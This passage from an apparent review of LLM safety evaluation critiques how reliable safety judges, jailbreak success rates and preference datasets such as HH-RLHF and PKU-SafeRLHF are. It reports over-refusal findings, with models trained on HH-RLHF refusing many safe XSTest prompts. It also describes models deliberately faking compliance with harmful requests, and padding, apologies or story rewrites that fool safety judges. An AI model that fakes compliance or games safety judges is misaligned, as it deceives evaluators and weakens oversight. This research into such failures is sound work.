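These corrections save less human labeling than one might expect. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the 5-point gap between A and B to within 5 points, and the judge has the error rates in the table's third row for A and second row for B. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, the Rogan-Gladen formula needs about 800 randomly chosen human labels per method. Estimating the gap from human labels alone would take about 330 per method, and prediction-powered inference would take about 230. At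 the price Dubois and colleagues paid for preference labels, the 460 labels that prediction-powered inference needs for both methods would cost about $140, although judging harm may require more careful and more expensive annotators.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for its corrected scores to be more precise than the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval. Han and Kim also cite a 2025 proof by Dorner and others that if a judge is no more accurate than the models it grades, correction can save at most half of the human labels.

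A small labelled sample can also leave the false positive rate too uncertain to estimate how often rare events occur. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. People labelled 164 pairs to measure its errors, and it wrongly matched 3 of the 94 that differed. The 95% interval for its false positive rate is about 0.7% to 9%. If a judge with the same test results flagged 5% of a model's answers as harmful, the true harm rate could be between zero and about 5%.

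*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate, and can treat groups of answers separately where the judge is less reliable. Even without human labels, a researcher can report how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between the two methods to reverse a result. For A and B, the false positive rates would have to differ by 3.9 percentage points. If A's true harm rate were 5% instead of 10%, they would have to differ by 7.4 points.

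## Whether safety judges recognise harmful answers

Developers of safety judges usually find that their judges agree with people on most answers, often about nine in ten, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found accuracy close to 50%. These results come from very different sets of answers, and neither set closely resembles what a model writes after preference training.

### How the audit chose its answers

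The audit used 100 requests from HarmBench and four target models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-27B. The researchers sent the requests unmodified and also ran several jailbreak attacks. One of these, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of each request.

Most attempts produced a refusal or irrelevant text, and having people read every answer would have exhausted the budget. The researchers therefore ran an existing judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only the answers it flagged. The labels ran from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful. Of the 6,642 labelled answers, the researchers labelled 2,370 and paid annotators labelled the other 4,272.

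The paper describes these as 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also reports that each step up the scale had fewer answers than the one before, so the top three levels can hold at most 60% of them, not 78%. People therefore judged only about 22% of the answers StrongREJECT had flagged to be harmful.

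For the main test, the researchers kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every combination of model and attack. This left 2,746 answers, on which random guessing would be right half the time. They measured how four judges performed under three kinds of shift.

- **Attack.** Accuracy varied from one attack to another, but no attack was hard to judge on every model.
- **Model.** On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge overall.
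- **Topic.** Accuracy differed between categories of harm, and even more between individual requests.

A poorly chosen cut-off score could explain low accuracy, so the researchers also calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have let it reliably separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

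### What "coin flip" means here

One judge had already misjudged every harmless answer in the test, and similar judges tend to make similar mistakes, so these figures don't show that safety judges are right half the time on ordinary answers.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, of which 500 are harmful. Judges A and B each catch 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. A flags 450 harmful answers and 950 harmless ones. If a researcher draws a balanced test set from those flags, A will score 50%, because it flagged everything in the set. If B also flags 80% of A's false alarms and 95% of the harmful answers that A caught, B will score 57.5%. Both judges would look nearly useless on the test set despite being 90% accurate overall.

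The audit also provides no information about the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it passed. The audit therefore can't be used to estimate any judge's sensitivity on a model's full output, which is the most important measure when a paper reports that a model has become safe.

It is still strong evidence about flagged answers. It suggests that asking a second judge does little to weed out the first judge's false alarms. Larger panels didn't help much either, as the judges' average scores had no clear correlation with the human ratings. The researchers also measured agreement with a score of $1 - H(p)$, where $p$ is the share of judges that call an answer harmful and $H$ is the binary entropy. The score is 1 if all four judges agree and 0 if they split evenly. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

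### Correcting attack success for false alarms

If only some flagged answers are harmful, the reported attack success rate is too high. To correct for this, the audit multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N can make thousands of attempts, and the judge may wrongly flag a harmless answer on any of them.

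The audit recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, a single flagged answer is probably harmless, but among 12 flagged answers there is a 95% chance that at least one is harmful. This calculation assumes independent errors, but a request that produces one false positive will probably produce others.

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed harms. The full correction also divides by sensitivity:

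$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{sensitivity}}$$

A safety judge can miss most harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested judges on 596 labelled answers, about 45% of them harmful. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model prompted to act as a judge, flagged only about 8% of the answers. Its precision was 94%, meaning that 94% of the answers it flagged were harmful, but its sensitivity was 17%, meaning that it caught only 17% of the harmful answers. Correcting for precision alone leaves the estimate at about 8%, while also dividing by sensitivity gives about 45%. Gao didn't tune the prompt, so a better one might have caught more.

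The audit also produced two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests that judges handled most consistently, which raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the paper gives as both 57% and 53%. Some of that improvement is probably luck if the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. JudgeStressTest collects 971 answers on which at most one judge matched the human label. To check that these answers are hard in general, the researchers tested each judge on answers chosen because other judges had got them wrong. One judge was 54% accurate overall but only 17% accurate on answers that all the others had got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%.

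### Apologies, stories and padding

Small changes in wording can change a judge's safety verdict even when the harmful content stays the same. *Safer or Luckier?* tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that was identical except for an opening apology for being unable to respond, so the correct verdict was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. The figure was 76 points for GPT-4o-mini and −49 for Command R, which preferred the copy without the apology. The apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus.

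In the second test, which was closer to ordinary use, judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every answer from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 12 with GPT-4o-mini. Length, which strongly affects some general judges, changed win rates by no more than about 2 points here.

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the HarmBench comparison of RAD with Safe RLHF, where the CVaR version led by less than four percentage points. An apology effect of 12 points is much larger than that lead, but it is an extreme case. Real models don't apologise before every harmful answer, and an apology usually comes with a refusal. Still, a modest difference in how often two models apologise and then comply could decide a comparison this close.

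A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to how easily apologies sway it. The 11 judges matched human majority votes on 62% to 71% of pairs, and Command R Plus, the most resistant to apologies, was among the lowest at 62%. A panel chosen to include judges with opposite biases did better than most single judges, but apologies still affected it.

Safety classifiers have different weaknesses. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time. The classifiers were less steady:

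| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Missed, as a story | Harmless answers flagged, original | Flagged, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

With 50 harmful answers, each one counts for two percentage points, so only the larger changes are reliable. The bullet-point versions made almost no difference.

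Padding answers with harmless text caused more errors. When Eiras and colleagues put such text before and after each answer, WildGuard missed every harmful one. HarmBench's classifier still worked on that version, but its miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as the amount of appended harmless text increased.

That classifier does recognise harmful content that follows a refusal. In Gao's tests, adding a refusal sentence reversed only 0.4% of its correct harmful verdicts, compared with 39% to 88% for three small prompted models. This is probably because *HarmBench* (2024) included answers that refuse and then comply in its tests for classifiers. Developers can evidently fix a known weakness, but fixing one style problem doesn't fix the others.

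### Answers that only sound harmful

A judge can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) studied answers that appear to help with a harmful request but are deliberately useless. In one example, a model describes how to synthesise two poisons that don't exist.

Researchers first gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking compliance. Many models often faked compliance, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. The researchers found no clear explanation for the difference. Because the prompt offered faking as an option, the results don't show how often models do this unprompted.

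In a second experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed models to fake compliance and had eight well-known judges, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Llama Guard, score the answers. All eight scored many fake answers as harmful, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. Llama Guard mislabelled the fewest, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to miss harmful answers of every kind.

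Whether flagging a convincing fake is a mistake depends on the judge's definition of harm. *HarmBench* counts an answer as a success for the attacker if it is a clear attempt at what was asked, even if the resulting code or recipe doesn't work, so flagging the fake is arguably correct by that standard. It is harder to defend in StrongREJECT, which is meant to measure how useful the answer would be.

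Examining a model's internal activations may be a better test. Panfilov and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read these activations, to detect dishonesty. On three open models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged over 99% of the fake answers and under 5% of answers to ordinary instructions. To check that the probes detected real deception, the researchers used maths problems rewritten with harmful themes, where a deliberately wrong answer is easy to identify. The probes worked well on most of the larger models but failed on those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are closer in size to the models used in preference papers.

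The small models in those papers are more likely to write useless instructions accidentally than deliberately. A judge that checks whether the model attempted to comply with a harmful request will count such an answer as harmful, while a judge that checks whether the answer is useful may not. Two papers can therefore report different harm rates for identical behaviour.

### Why validation studies look better

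Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, validated their judge against scores from five human labellers on 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks. The judge gives refusals 0 and scores other answers up to 1 by how specific and convincing they are. Its scores differed from the human scores by 0.077 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking.

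Many of those answers were probably easy to judge. Few jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so Souly and colleagues added a fourth whose developers had removed its safety training. Together, the models produced many clear refusals and many clearly compliant answers. On answers that people scored above zero, the average error was 0.196, about two and a half times as large. A judge that recognises refusals can do well on such a test and still misjudge partial or borderline answers.

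The figure also depends on the model that applies the rubric. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested the same rubric with three other models against StrongREJECT's human labels and found average errors of 0.24 to 0.39. Although that paper was promoting a rival method, its results suggest that researchers who substitute a new model can't assume the original validation still applies.

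Llama Guard's main test was even closer to its training data. For *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues took prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, generated answers with an internal Llama model, and had their own team label 13,997 prompt-answer pairs. They randomly assigned three quarters of the pairs to training and the rest to testing. A random split shows how well the classifier handles more answers of the same kind, but not how well it handles answers from another model. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), Llama Guard agreed with expert labels on 72.0% of a different set of 300 answers. Labelling every answer harmless would have scored 63%, since 190 of the 300 were harmless. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B both exceeded 90%.

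More recent evidence favours the judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of them on two labelled sets. StrongREJECT was 89.5% accurate on the first set and 93.0% accurate on the second. The second set contains no refusals, so spotting refusals can't explain StrongREJECT's accuracy there. But only 73 of that set's 330 answers are harmful, so a judge that passed every answer would have been 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate on the same set, but about a third of the answers it flagged were harmless.

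Results for HarmBench's classifier show how much depends on the choice of answers:

| Answers | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 596 collected to validate this classifier | 90% | Gao |
| 400 from five attacks, including refusals | 88% | Mu |
| 100 from JailbreakBench's set, half harmful | 83% | Eiras and colleagues |
| All 300 from JailbreakBench's set | 78% | *JailbreakBench* |
| Plain requests to the larger Gemma, StrongREJECT's flags only, half harmful | 58% | *A Coin Flip for Safety* |
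| The same for Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | *A Coin Flip for Safety* |

The first four rows suggest that the judge is decent but does somewhat worse on unfamiliar data. The large drop comes in the last two rows, where another judge's flags determined which answers people labelled. The target models and the human rating scale also changed, so this selection may not explain the whole drop. But a judge can be right about most of a model's output and still perform close to chance on the answers that other judges flag.

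### Judging a newly trained model

Researchers validated these judges mostly on answers from ready-made chat models such as GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2. Researchers who study robust preference training use the judges to score answers from models they have just trained, which are often much smaller. They usually send requests without a jailbreak, which removes one source of unusual text, but the training itself changes how a model writes.

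The error rates in *Know Thy Judge* show how this could mislead. Suppose two methods produce models that both give harmful answers 20% of the time, but one model writes in bullet points and the other in a narrative style. HarmBench's classifier missed 14% of harmful bullet-point answers and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless ones, so the first model's measured harm rate would be 30%. The classifier's error rates for stories would give the second model a measured rate of 24%, so the second method would appear to produce a fifth fewer harmful answers than the first. Two variants of DPO will rarely differ this much in style, but methods that teach different kinds of refusal might.

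Writing a precise definition of harm into the judge's instructions may help less than hoped. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the supplied definition or context conflicted with their existing standard of safety. A paper that trains on PKU-SafeRLHF's categories and uses a general model to judge by them may therefore still be measuring the judge's own standard.

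Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Current frontier models may do better, but that needs testing on the answers in question. As part of that testing, researchers could follow Gao's recommendation to add harmless text around answers that a judge has correctly flagged and report how often its verdict changes. Once people have confirmed that the original answers are harmful, the altered versions need no new labels. The check could be run separately for each training method. If adding a refusal sentence reverses 5% of verdicts on one method's answers and 40% on the other's, the judge is unlikely to be treating the two methods alike. *Judge Reliability Harness* provides software for similar checks, and none of the four judges in its preliminary tests was reliable in every setting.

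Such checks can't reveal harmful answers that the judge misses in every wording, so people still have to read some of the answers it passed.

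## What HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain and leave out

Even a perfect judge grades only answers to the prompts researchers choose. Many of the prompts in papers on robust and risk-aware training come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF or from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two related datasets from Peking University.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to chat with language models, nearly all of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and chose one to continue with. In the helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with a text-based task and chose the more helpful answer. In the red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and chose the *more harmful* answer, so the published dataset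 labels the less harmful one as preferred.

The researchers left harm undefined so that workers would use their own intuitions. They selected workers for the quality of their writing, not the accuracy of their labels. When they made their first selection, about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data, so HH-RLHF may reflect the preferences of a fairly small group.

Each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so the data rarely show a model handling a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a model could probably get a very good red-teaming score with replies like "I can't answer that." Some of their early models recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure.

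### What the "harmless" answers look like

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 preferred answers in the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF. The model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or said it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. In one conversation, a user wants to frame a homeless man for murder, and the preferred answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead.

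One author labelled each answer, and harm is partly a matter of opinion. When the researchers labelled 400 answers a second time, agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.50), but the totals in each category barely changed, so the percentages are more reliable than any single label.

These findings weaken the usual test on HH-RLHF, in which a judge compares the trained model's answer with the one annotators preferred. On red-teaming prompts, about 88% of those preferred answers are harmful or useless, so a high win rate against them is weak evidence that a model is safe and helpful. Preference accuracy has a similar problem, because in over 40% of these pairs the correct ranking puts one harmful answer above another.

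The prompts in HH-RLHF also vary widely in seriousness. Some are about violent crimes, while one is about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity labels, so a safety score weights both kinds equally.

### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the opening questions from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, added questions from a Chinese safety dataset, and used the small model Alpaca-7B to generate several answers to each. As in Safe RLHF, crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe and ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

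Under the guidelines, the more detailed and workable of two plans for a crime counts as more helpful. A method can therefore learn from the data how much less helpful it is to refuse than to comply.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the separate rankings and adds a single overall preference for the same pairs. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, following instructions to produce questions that broke a safety guideline, at three levels of severity. A model then invented a motive for the user. For example, it opened a question about poisoning a boss with a complaint that the boss had cut the user's salary. Prompts like this make the user's bad intentions obvious, so they are probably easier to refuse than requests from someone who hides such intentions.

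| | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Crowdworkers' conversations | 16,851 opening questions | 44,600, mostly model-written |
| Answers | Mostly from 52-billion-parameter models | Alpaca-7B | Three Alpaca models of 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Labellers | Crowdworkers, largely in the US | About 70 crowdworkers in China | 28 crowdworkers, assisted by GPT-4 |
| Preference pairs | About 169,000, 73% for helpfulness | 361,903 for each ranking | 166,800 |
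| Agreement | 63% between researchers and crowdworkers | 61% on harmlessness, 62% on helpfulness, 82% on safe or unsafe | 84% between researchers and crowdworkers |

PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 categories of harm, including cybercrime, human trafficking, privacy violation and environmental damage. Some categories overlap. For example, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. Unlike BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF has no separate categories for self-harm, child abuse or misinformation about laws and safety.

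Of the three severity levels, minor harm is harm a person can deal with alone, moderate harm needs the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. Under these definitions, the death of one person is moderate harm. A model can therefore do well on the "severe" prompts without being tested on requests for help with killing one person.

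Severity is also harder to recognise than harm. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF labels caught 94% of unsafe answers but graded only 64% of the severe ones as severe.

### How many labels are wrong

Agreement rates give a rough estimate of label error. Suppose every pair has a correct label, and two labellers each get it wrong with probability $e$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

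$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

For HH-RLHF, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. The same calculation gives 27% for the harmlessness rankings in BeaverTails and 10% for its safe or unsafe labels. These figures count every disagreement as a mistake, though some must reflect differences of opinion. They also leave out mistakes that both labellers make.

With 25% of labels wrong, a policy that ranked every pair correctly would have a preference accuracy of 75%. Bai and colleagues' final preference model matched 74% of labels on the first batch of data and 67% on the last, where the answers were better and harder to tell apart. A method that scores well above 75% on such data may be learning the labellers' habits. With this much label noise, the data aren't clean even when an experimenter flips 0% of the labels.

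PKU-SafeRLHF's figure is much higher, at 84%, but its labellers didn't work independently. GPT-4 recommended a label and gave reasons before the crowdworker decided, and it later carried out the first quality check. This may have corrected careless mistakes, but it could also have biased the labels toward GPT-4's judgments. If so, a related OpenAI model used as the judge would share some of the training data's errors.

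### Duplicates and shared origins

BeaverTails deliberately includes duplicate question-answer pairs, because several crowdworkers labelled each pair. Its larger version has 333,963 labelled rows but only 99,734 different pairs. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 90% of the rows to training and 10% to testing. If a pair appears in three rows and one of them is in the test set, there is a 99% chance that the training set contains the same pair.

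BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF both have about six different answers per prompt, so even with the copies removed, a random split of the answers would put most test prompts in the training data. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split.

The datasets also overlap in origin. BeaverTails reuses questions from Anthropic's red-teaming, and the developers of Llama Guard took prompts from the same source. A method that does well on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, with Llama Guard as the judge, has therefore not passed three independent tests.

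### What the prompts cannot test

Conversations in HH-RLHF average only two or three turns before the answers that workers compare. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF consist of single questions, with answers of at most 512 tokens. Horwitz and colleagues open their paper on risk-sensitive games with chatbots that drew people into delusions lasting weeks, but they train and test on PKU-SafeRLHF, which can't show whether a method prevents that kind of harm.

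All three datasets contain only text, so their labels don't cover actions a model takes with tools. A model that refuses to describe a cyberattack might still delete a user's files when it controls a computer.

**Other languages.** The prompts and answers are in English. Good scores don't show that a model would refuse the same request in another language.

**Deception.** The BeaverTails guidelines tell labellers to ignore honesty unless a falsehood concerns law, morality or personal safety. They count an invented account of January 6th as safe. HH-RLHF's instructions told workers to reward honesty, but the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. PKU-SafeRLHF penalises factual errors in its helpfulness ranking and has a harm category for psychological manipulation. Neither dataset tests whether a model would mislead its user to reach its own goal.

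**Refusals of harmless requests.** Nearly all the prompts used for safety scores are meant to be harmful, so refusing is rarely a mistake. Helpfulness scores on those prompts can show whether the model gave a would-be poisoner useful information, but not whether it would refuse to explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

### A model that refuses everything

Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. One model gives sensible, safe replies to 98 of them and harmful replies to two, so its harm rate is 2%. Another model answers every message with "I can't help with that," so its harm rate is zero. If the test measures only harmlessness, the second model ranks higher even though it is useless.

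XSTest, which Röttger and others published in 2023, also tests whether models refuse safe prompts. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which contain alarming words or mention groups that are often targets of abuse. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the unsafe prompts but the worst possible score on the safe ones.

Chehbouni and colleagues used XSTest to measure what models learn from HH-RLHF. They trained three small models with DPO, first on the helpfulness conversations alone and then on the full dataset, and sampled 25 answers to each prompt.

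| Model | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything (hypothetical) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large, helpfulness data only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large, full HH-RLHF | 61.2% | 33.7% | 27.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, full HH-RLHF | 44.2% | 16.0% | 28.2 |
| OPT 2.7B, full HH-RLHF | 62.5% | 26.0% | 36.6 |

GPT-2 is no better than Pythia at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. It looks 17 percentage points safer on unsafe prompts alone, but it also refuses about 18 points more of the safe prompts.

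Many of these refusals were failures to understand the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after full training. When they asked Pythia how to terminate a contract, it produced an apology for not understanding the question. The model probably learned this from the failed answers that make up 44.5% of the preferred "harmless" ones.

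Refusal rates also differed between groups. In a larger set of prompts that varied only the group mentioned, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions about African Americans and 20% of those about older people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming conversations than in the helpfulness ones, so a model could learn to treat the words themselves as signs of danger. The researchers tested this by removing every training example whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, about 4% of the data. GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2%, but Pythia's rose slightly, from 16.0% to 17.2%.

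### Safety scores and general ability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of many models a single capability score, a weighted average of its results on standard tests, with weights chosen to best capture the differences between models. It then measured how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

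This objection is weaker against papers that train the same base model with several methods, because the models start with the same abilities. It still applies if one method makes the model better at following instructions in general. Low capability can also raise a harmlessness score. A model too weak to explain how to make a bomb may look safe, just as failed answers in HH-RLHF looked safe to the crowdworkers who preferred them. Reporting a capability score for each trained model would help readers recognise both cases.

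### Whether gains carry over to other tests

Large gains from safety training seem to carry over to prompts from outside the training data. After training on the full HH-RLHF data, the models that Chehbouni and colleagues tested wrote less toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, which was not used in training. For GPT-2, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 54% to 16%. Some of that improvement may come from models apologising instead of continuing the text.

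Among the seven versions of RAD that Chittepu and colleagues tested, those with the most safe answers on BeaverTails did not do best against Safe RLHF on HarmBench. The rank correlation between the share of safe answers on BeaverTails and the margin of wins over losses on HarmBench is about 0.1. Seven noisy results can't rule out a real relationship, but they give no reason to expect a lead of a few points on BeaverTails to hold on new prompts.

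### The case for old, shared datasets

Defenders can accept all these faults and still value the datasets, because everyone can use the same data to compare methods. If two methods learn from the same flawed labels, the flaws are the same for both, and researchers can show that one objective fits a set of preferences better than another even if the preferences are unwise. This argument fits how researchers use the data. In a survey of 100 prominent papers citing HH-RLHF's source, Chehbouni and colleagues found that fewer than half were about safety. Many used the dataset to test optimisation methods or cited it as background.

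The argument works within a paper, where the researchers train every method themselves. It works much less well between papers, because a shared dataset name often hides different experiments:

| Work | Data and labels | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | HH-RLHF, human labels | GPT-4's preference over the annotators' preferred answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | HH-RLHF, human labels | Preference accuracy, drift and AlpacaEval win rate |
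| *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* | 10,000 BeaverTails examples, relabelled by models | Scores from the models that supplied the labels |
| Chittepu and colleagues | BeaverTails, human labels | Scores from a newly trained cost model |
| Horwitz and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | Wins against eight opponents, according to a judge and a cost model |

These results shouldn't be ranked against one another. In the synthetic experiments of *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), the relabelling models were trained on all of BeaverTails, including the examples held out for testing. That is legitimate for testing whether a method recovers those models' preferences, but the results can't show how well it satisfies people.

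Even a comparison within one paper can mix the effects of the method and the data. The BeaverTails paper credits its dataset with an improvement over HH-RLHF. In harmlessness comparisons against the original Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF trained on BeaverTails won 82.6%, while a model trained on HH-RLHF won 66.2%. But the HH-RLHF model used a simpler training method. A model trained with that kind of method on BeaverTails, using a single mixed preference label, won 68.6%. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the training method and the separate labels, not from better questions and answers.

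The size of a gain also depends on the combination of data and base model. Ji and colleagues used Safe RLHF to train three Alpaca models on BeaverTails and on PKU-SafeRLHF, and compared each result with the same model before Safe RLHF. The oldest Alpaca's harmlessness win rate was 83.7% with BeaverTails and 86.5% with PKU-SafeRLHF. The next-oldest model's was 63.8% with BeaverTails and 94.0% with PKU-SafeRLHF. To claim that a method is better in general, a researcher would need to repeat the comparison on more than one dataset, including at least one not derived from Anthropic's red-teaming prompts.

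## Tests of robustness to wrong labels and changed preferences

Nobody knows exactly which labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, or what a model's later users will want, so researchers usually simulate these problems by flipping some of the training labels, or by training a model on one artificial set of preferences and testing it on another. The results are evidence about how a method handles that kind of change, which often differs from the kind its theorem covers.

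| Method | What the theorem covers | What the main tests change |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Random label flips at a known rate | Random flips |
| Dr. DPO | Training data reweighted towards pairs the policy already fits | Random flips |
| WDPO and KLDPO | How closely training approaches the robust optimum | The weights on two reward functions |
| TPO | The same, with three kinds of shift | Topic mix, one word of the prompt, the weights on two reward functions |
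| DRPO | A wrong preference model or a wrong reference model, but not both | Which of the two is wrong, then ordinary comparisons |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | The average score from one cost model | Prompts, including jailbreaks |

### Labels flipped at random

*Provably Robust DPO* introduced rDPO, which assumes that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, whatever the prompt and whoever the labeller. The developer must also know $\varepsilon$. Write $u$ for the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ for DPO's loss on one pair. The corrected loss is

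$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(u) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(u) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,u$$

where $\ell(-u)$ is the loss the pair would have with the opposite label. Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels. For example, if everyone prefers answer A to answer B but flips leave only 90% of the labels in A's favour, the correction gives $(0.9-0.1)/0.8 = 100\%$.

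For log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely each answer is, the learned policy is guaranteed to approach the one that clean labels would have produced. The correction also magnifies random errors. At a flip rate of 40%, the divisor is 0.2, so these errors become five times as large, and averaging them out takes about 25 times as many pairs.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, which proposed Dr. DPO, included rDPO in a test that matches this assumption well. The researchers flipped up to 40% of the HH-RLHF training labels at random and trained Pythia-2.8B with several methods. They measured win rates with GPT-4, as Rafailov and colleagues had.

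| Method | Preference accuracy, no added flips | Preference accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Experimenters who flip labels to test robustness know what share they flipped, but not what share was already wrong. If a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random would leave about 45% wrong.

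A rough estimate of the flip rate may be good enough for rDPO, because random flips below 50% leave most labels on similar pairs correct. In Jian and Yang's tests, rDPO did best against random flips even though up to 40% of the labels were wrong and the largest assumed flip rate ($\varepsilon$) they tried was 0.2. However, they chose $\varepsilon$ using clean validation labels, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

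### Discounting labels that don't fit

Dr. DPO needs no estimate of the flip rate. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\ell(u)/\beta')\big]$$

which has the effect of weighting each pair in proportion to $\exp(-\ell(u)/\beta')$. A pair that the policy ranks contrary to its label has a high loss, so it gets little weight. The paper illustrates this with a correct pair whose loss is 0.1 and a flipped pair whose loss is 1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the weights are about 2 and 0. With the recommended default of $\beta' = 1$, the effect is much milder, with weights of 1.42 and 0.58.

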